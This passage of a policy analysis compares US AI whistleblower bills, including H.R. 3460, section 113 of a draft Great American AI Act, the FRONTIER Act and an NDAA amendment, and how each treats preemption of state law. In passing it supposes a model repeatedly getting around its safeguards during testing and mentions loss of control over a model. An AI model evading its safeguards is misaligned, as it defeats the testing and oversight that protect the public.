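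Obernolte and Lieu want much the same things from developers. Both would require companies to report serious incidents. Obernolte has proposed independent audits, and Lieu is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. The clearest difference is that Lieu wants the federal government to have the power to shut systems down. Obernolte did not list such a power among the main requirements of his own bill, though he does not appear to have publicly opposed the idea.

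### Preemption of state law

They have disagreed more clearly about preemption. LawAI described Obernolte as the driving force behind the preemption provision in the 2025 Republican budget bill. The House version would have paused enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years without replacing them with federal safety rules, but the Senate removed the provision. Obernolte was promoting it the same spring he introduced H.R. 3460.

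His position has since changed somewhat, and he now proposes federal duties for developers along with limits on the states. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. He argues that companies need uniform national standards instead of rules that vary by state.

Lieu accepts federal preemption of state AI laws in principle. In December 2025 he said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard." After President Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws that month, Lieu's office said that only Congress could create a national framework that preempts them. But in November 2026 he said he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones, according to Broadband Breakfast. He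 wants federal standards to be a minimum.

Suppose federal law gave developers 15 days to report a dangerous incident and a state gave them three. If the federal law were a floor, companies in that state would have to meet the three-day deadline, but if it were a ceiling, the state could not enforce that deadline. A floor lets states respond when Congress is slow, as it has been on AI, but a company might have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. A ceiling would be simpler for companies, but any weakness in the federal law would do much more harm.

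The two sponsors may be moving closer to agreement. On November 19 Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws that are more protective. She had not released the text by late November, so it is too early to tell whether Obernolte and Lieu will support the same rule.

### What they have said about whistleblowers

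Obernolte's main public comment on H.R. 3460 appeared in Grassley's announcement of May 15, 2025, which Obernolte's office also posted on its website. He said that protecting people who report AI security vulnerabilities was "a matter of national security," not just fairness at work. He added that as AI became more powerful and more deeply embedded in infrastructure, people who identified threats had to be able to speak up without fear of retaliation (*Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Sen. Chuck Grassley's office).

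Obernolte's comment matches the bill only loosely, because the bill's provision on AI security vulnerabilities covers the possible theft of a leading AI system, not threats to infrastructure. An engineer who found that hackers could take control of an AI system running a water plant would usually have to rely on the bill's protection for reports of serious dangers or breaches of federal law. Obernolte did not directly mention either of these categories, although they would probably cover far more reports than the provision on theft.

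Lieu has apparently said even less. Grassley named him as a House sponsor in his announcement but did not quote him. Grassley also used the announcement to criticize AI companies' nondisclosure agreements, which Obernolte's comment did not mention.

The closest thing to a statement from Lieu concerns the American Leadership in AI Act, which he and Obernolte introduced in April 2026. Their announcement included one line on supporting whistleblowers who expose AI-related risks and misconduct. The next month, Lieu told CNBC that the package was "not designed to be controversial," in an interview republished as *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). He was describing the whole package, which avoided both preemption and testing requirements. He therefore seems to consider whistleblower protection one of the easier AI measures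 for the two parties to agree on.

Lieu could use his warnings about rogue agents to make a stronger case for H.R. 3460, though his August op-ed did not mention whistleblowers. The government cannot order a company to shut down a dangerous system if it does not know about the danger. The AI Kill Switch Act relies on companies to report incidents after they happen and excludes structured testing. H.R. 3460 has no such exclusion, so an employee who saw a model repeatedly get around its safeguards in a test could warn an agency before the company released the model.

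## Whistleblower protection in the sponsors' 2026 bills

While H.R. 3460 stayed in committee, its sponsors tried to pass its protections as part of larger bills. Lieu and Obernolte copied them into an AI package in April 2026. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a different version that seems to drop protection for workers who report lawful but dangerous conduct, although a cross-reference may restore it. Later that month, Grassley and Coons tried to attach the protections to the annual defense bill.

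### The American Leadership in AI Act

Lieu introduced H.R. 8516, the American Leadership in AI Act, with Obernolte on April 27. Sections 521 and 522 repeat H.R. 3460 almost word for word, so a worker would have essentially the same rights under either bill. The package combines more than 20 proposals. Its other provisions include research grants, technical standards and a tax credit for cybersecurity training (U.S. House of Representatives, *American Leadership in AI Act*, 2026). The whistleblower sections are in the same title as measures on explicit deepfakes and AI-assisted fraud.

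Because the package leaves out preemption, whistleblower groups could support it without accepting new limits on state law. But few of its sections appear to impose duties on AI companies, so it would give workers few new violations to report. AI safety researchers would benefit mostly from the provision on substantial and specific dangers, which applies even if no one has broken a law.

H.R. 8516 went to seven committees. Science, Space, and Technology has the lead, and six others, including Education and Workforce, may consider the parts within their jurisdiction. The package could stall in more committees than H.R. 3460, but it has a procedural advantage because the Speaker decides how long the other six have. If the Science Committee approved the package and House leaders wanted a vote, Education and Workforce could not delay the whistleblower text indefinitely.

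### Section 113 of the Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on June 4 as a discussion draft, meaning text published for comment before formal introduction. The 269-page draft would impose the first broad federal safety duties on the largest AI developers, and its Section 113 covers whistleblowers.

Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* keeps nearly all of H.R. 3460's procedures and protections, including the list of who may receive reports, the Labor Department complaint, the right to go to court after 180 days, double back pay and the ban on waivers. It also keeps the unclear wording on time limits for lawsuits. The important changes are to what a worker may report.

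The draft's definition of an AI violation keeps breaches of federal law but drops H.R. 3460's danger provision and AI security vulnerabilities. Omitting the vulnerabilities is surprising because they were the subject of Obernolte's main public comment on H.R. 3460.

LawAI had called the protection for reports of danger the original bill's most important feature. The draft appears to omit it. The draft's official *Section-by-Section Summary* describes section 113 only as protecting people who lawfully report "a violation of federal AI law."

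However, the summary leaves out that section 113 also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of section 2302(b) of title 5, the law for federal employees. Gitau and colleagues note that one of those paragraphs, (b)(8), is the source of H.R. 3460's danger standard. The danger provision may therefore survive by cross-reference.

A company would have two good arguments against this reading. The first is that section 2302 protects federal employees and applicants for federal jobs, so a private engineer cannot make a disclosure "under" it. The second is that importing all of paragraph (8) into section 113 would turn a section about AI whistleblowers into a general whistleblower law for almost the whole private sector, because the paragraph covers any violation of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds and abuse of authority, whether or not AI is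 involved. A court would probably want clearer evidence that Congress intended such a large change.

A worker would have a strong reply to the first argument. Section 113 applies to employers in commerce, not to federal agencies, so the cross-reference would do almost nothing if it covered only federal employees. It is also unlikely to be an accidental leftover, because the drafters carried it through the rest of the section, where the provisions on investigations and on reports to supervisors both refer separately to information, disclosures and conduct. A court could still use the section's heading to limit the cross-reference to dangers and misconduct connected with AI.

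The worker's reading seems somewhat better, but nobody should have to rely on it when deciding whether to risk her job. Under that reading, the draft would be more protective than H.R. 3460 in several ways. Section 2302 does not require a failure to respond appropriately to the danger, a requirement that Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete from H.R. 3460. It covers violations of any law, with no distinction between federal and state. It also protects federal employees who refuse an illegal order or help a colleague make a disclosure, and Gitau and colleagues want to add both protections to H.R. 3460.

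The table compares the two texts. The cross-reference has no effect for private workers under the narrow reading, while under the broad reading it applies to AI-related reports.

| What the worker reports | H.R. 3460 protects her? | Section 113, narrow reading | Section 113, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breach of federal law on AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A serious but lawful danger to the public that managers have ignored | Yes | No | Yes |
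| The same danger, before managers have had time to respond | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| A security lapse that could let someone steal a leading model | Yes | Only if the lapse breaks federal law | Yes, if it breaks a law or seriously endangers the public |
| A breach of a state AI law that creates no serious danger | No | No | Probably |

Even the broad reading could leave a gap on national security. H.R. 3460 lists dangers to national security separately from dangers to public safety and public health, but paragraph (8) does not. Dangers to national security and public safety often overlap. For example, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon threatens both. A worker who reported that a foreign government could copy her company's model might have more trouble showing a specific danger to public safety.

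### A lawful but dangerous practice

Suppose an engineer works for a company that sells AI software to ambulance services. She discovers that the software sometimes sends crews to the wrong address when many calls arrive at once. Her managers refuse to fix the problem or warn customers until the company has signed a large contract, and no federal law requires them to do either.

Under H.R. 3460, she could tell a member of Congress and rely on the danger provision, since her managers have already refused to act. Under section 113, she would first have to persuade the Labor Department or a court to accept the broad reading of the cross-reference. The company could fire her and dispute that reading for years. Even if she eventually won, other employees might have learned to keep quiet.

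The change would matter less at the largest AI developers, because the draft would create new federal duties for them. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework for its most advanced models. The framework would have to explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and responds to serious incidents. A company that broke its own framework would be breaking federal law, and an employee could report that as an AI violation. This comes close to Luskin's proposal to protect reports that a company has ignored its own safety protocols.

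The draft would also forbid developers from knowingly making false statements about catastrophic risk in the reports they publish with new models. An employee who saw her company misdescribe a dangerous test result would therefore have a clear violation to report, which she might not have today.

But a developer may not yet have violated a new duty when an employee needs to report a danger. Under the draft, developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, or 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The draft would also require a confidential channel for any member of the public to report an incident to the center.

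Suppose an employee used this channel on the third day because she expected her company to play down the incident. The company would still have 12 days to file its own report, so it might not have broken any law. On the narrow reading, section 113 would then not protect her for using a channel that the same draft created. Congress could fix this by restoring the danger provision or by directly protecting reports of critical safety incidents.

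The sections on safety frameworks and independent audits would also expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them, but section 113 has no end date. Workers would keep the right to report violations of federal AI law after much of that law had expired. H.R. 3460's danger provision avoids this problem because it does not depend on other AI legislation.

### Preemption of state rules on model development

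Section 121 of the draft would stop states from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban would cover existing and new laws and expire after three years. "Development" means what a developer does before making a model available for use, including training it, testing it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

The ban has important exceptions. States could still regulate what happens once a model is in use, so a law on bias in AI hiring tools would survive. General laws and common law claims would also survive, including negligence suits against developers. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident and audit reports, and could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day from developers that broke the federal rules.

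The case for uniform rules is especially strong for model development, because a company trains a model once and then offers it in every state. According to the draft's findings, AI development needs uniform federal oversight because it affects the national economy and international competitiveness. The proposal is also less drastic than it might appear, because the main federal duties and the ban on state rules would expire together after three years unless Congress acted.

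The ban has no delayed start date, but developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire independent auditors. States might therefore lose their rules on model development a year before the main federal rules took effect. Congress could easily avoid this by starting the ban when the federal duties begin.

Whistleblower groups had already objected to this kind of bargain in their coalition letter of December 2, 2025. House Republican leaders had recently been trying to add preemption to that year's defense bill. The letter predated Obernolte and Trahan's draft by six months, so it did not address section 121's exceptions or three-year limit. Still, the groups would have good reason to see the draft as a worse deal, because it combines preemption with what may be a weaker version of the protection they wanted.

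Preemption also matters to whistleblowers because it changes what counts as a violation. Some state whistleblower laws protect workers only when they report lawbreaking. If the draft suspended state rules on training and testing, workers would have fewer state violations to report, even if every state whistleblower law stayed in force. The draft's federal duties would replace some of those rules, but only for the most advanced models and mostly for the largest companies.

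By contrast, H.R. 3460 has no preemption clause. It would add a federal claim and leave workers free to use any stronger state protection.

### Would the draft displace SB 53?

California's SB 53 has whistleblower protections for employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most advanced models. These employees may report violations of SB 53, as well as specific and substantial dangers resulting from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the California attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act. The law also forbids contracts and policies that prevent such reports, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

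These rules protect far fewer people than H.R. 3460 would. An engineer who trains models but isn't responsible for safety incidents might not qualify, and the danger reported must be catastrophic. But SB 53 expressly protects reports about danger, so it could protect a safety researcher in California better than section 113 if courts adopted the narrow reading.

Section 121 does not mention whistleblowers, and its effect on SB 53 is uncertain. The best argument that SB 53's whistleblower rules would survive is that they regulate how a company treats its employees. The draft's definition of development covers training, testing and release decisions, and firing an employee does not fall into any of these categories.

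A developer would reply that SB 53 is not a general employment law because it applies only to companies that build advanced models. The developer could add that the whistleblower rules help enforce California's safety requirements, so they should be invalid if those requirements are. The developer's case is weaker because a law can apply only to AI developers without regulating how they develop AI. The whistleblower rules would therefore probably remain in force, although a developer could use the uncertainty to contest a whistleblower's claim.

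The draft is more likely to preempt SB 53's other requirements, especially those on how companies assess and manage risks before release. If it did, a California employee could still report a catastrophic danger, but her right to report violations of SB 53 would cover much less. California's general whistleblower statute would almost certainly survive because it is a law of general applicability. It also covers violations of federal law, so it could protect an employee who reported a breach of the draft's new duties.

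Congress could remove most of this doubt by adding one sentence stating that section 121 does not affect state laws against retaliation. This would put little burden on developers, since those laws do not regulate how they train or test models.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte followed the draft with a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. Whistleblower protection does not appear to be among its main provisions. If the bill has no equivalent of the draft's section 113, it keeps the draft's safety duties but drops the protection for the employees most likely to know when a company breaks them.

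The FRONTIER Act could still make H.R. 3460 more useful if Congress passed both. Each new duty it placed on developers would create another kind of federal violation that workers could report under H.R. 3460, and that bill's danger provision would cover serious risks that the duties missed.

The bill's preemption clause also seems less likely than section 121 to override SB 53's whistleblower rules, because a ban on retaliation is not clearly a rule about risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's proposed revision would reduce the risk further.

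### The defense bill amendment

Grassley and Coons took a simpler approach than the House sponsors. On June 24 they submitted Senate amendment 6115 to S. 4784, the Senate's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027. The amendment's language is nearly identical to H.R. 3460's, so it probably keeps the danger provision and would protect the ambulance engineer without a dispute over a cross-reference.

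The defense bill is an attractive place to attach other legislation because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, but most amendments to a defense bill never get a separate vote. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that the Senate ordered amendment 6115 "to lie on the table," meaning senators could take it up later. The Senate did not vote on it that day, when senators submitted more than 230 amendments to the bill.

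The amendment could still have reached the final law in other ways. Senate leaders often pass uncontroversial amendments together as a package. The House also groups amendments. For its defense bill, the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists groups that share up to 40 minutes of debate. House and Senate negotiators can also add a provision when they merge the two bills, but they usually want agreement from the leaders of the committees responsible for the subject. The labor committees that have not acted on H.R. 3460 or S. 1792 could still block the protections this way.

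As of December 5, there are no known reports that the Senate adopted amendment 6115, that the House added similar language to H.R. 8800, or that negotiators included it in a final text.
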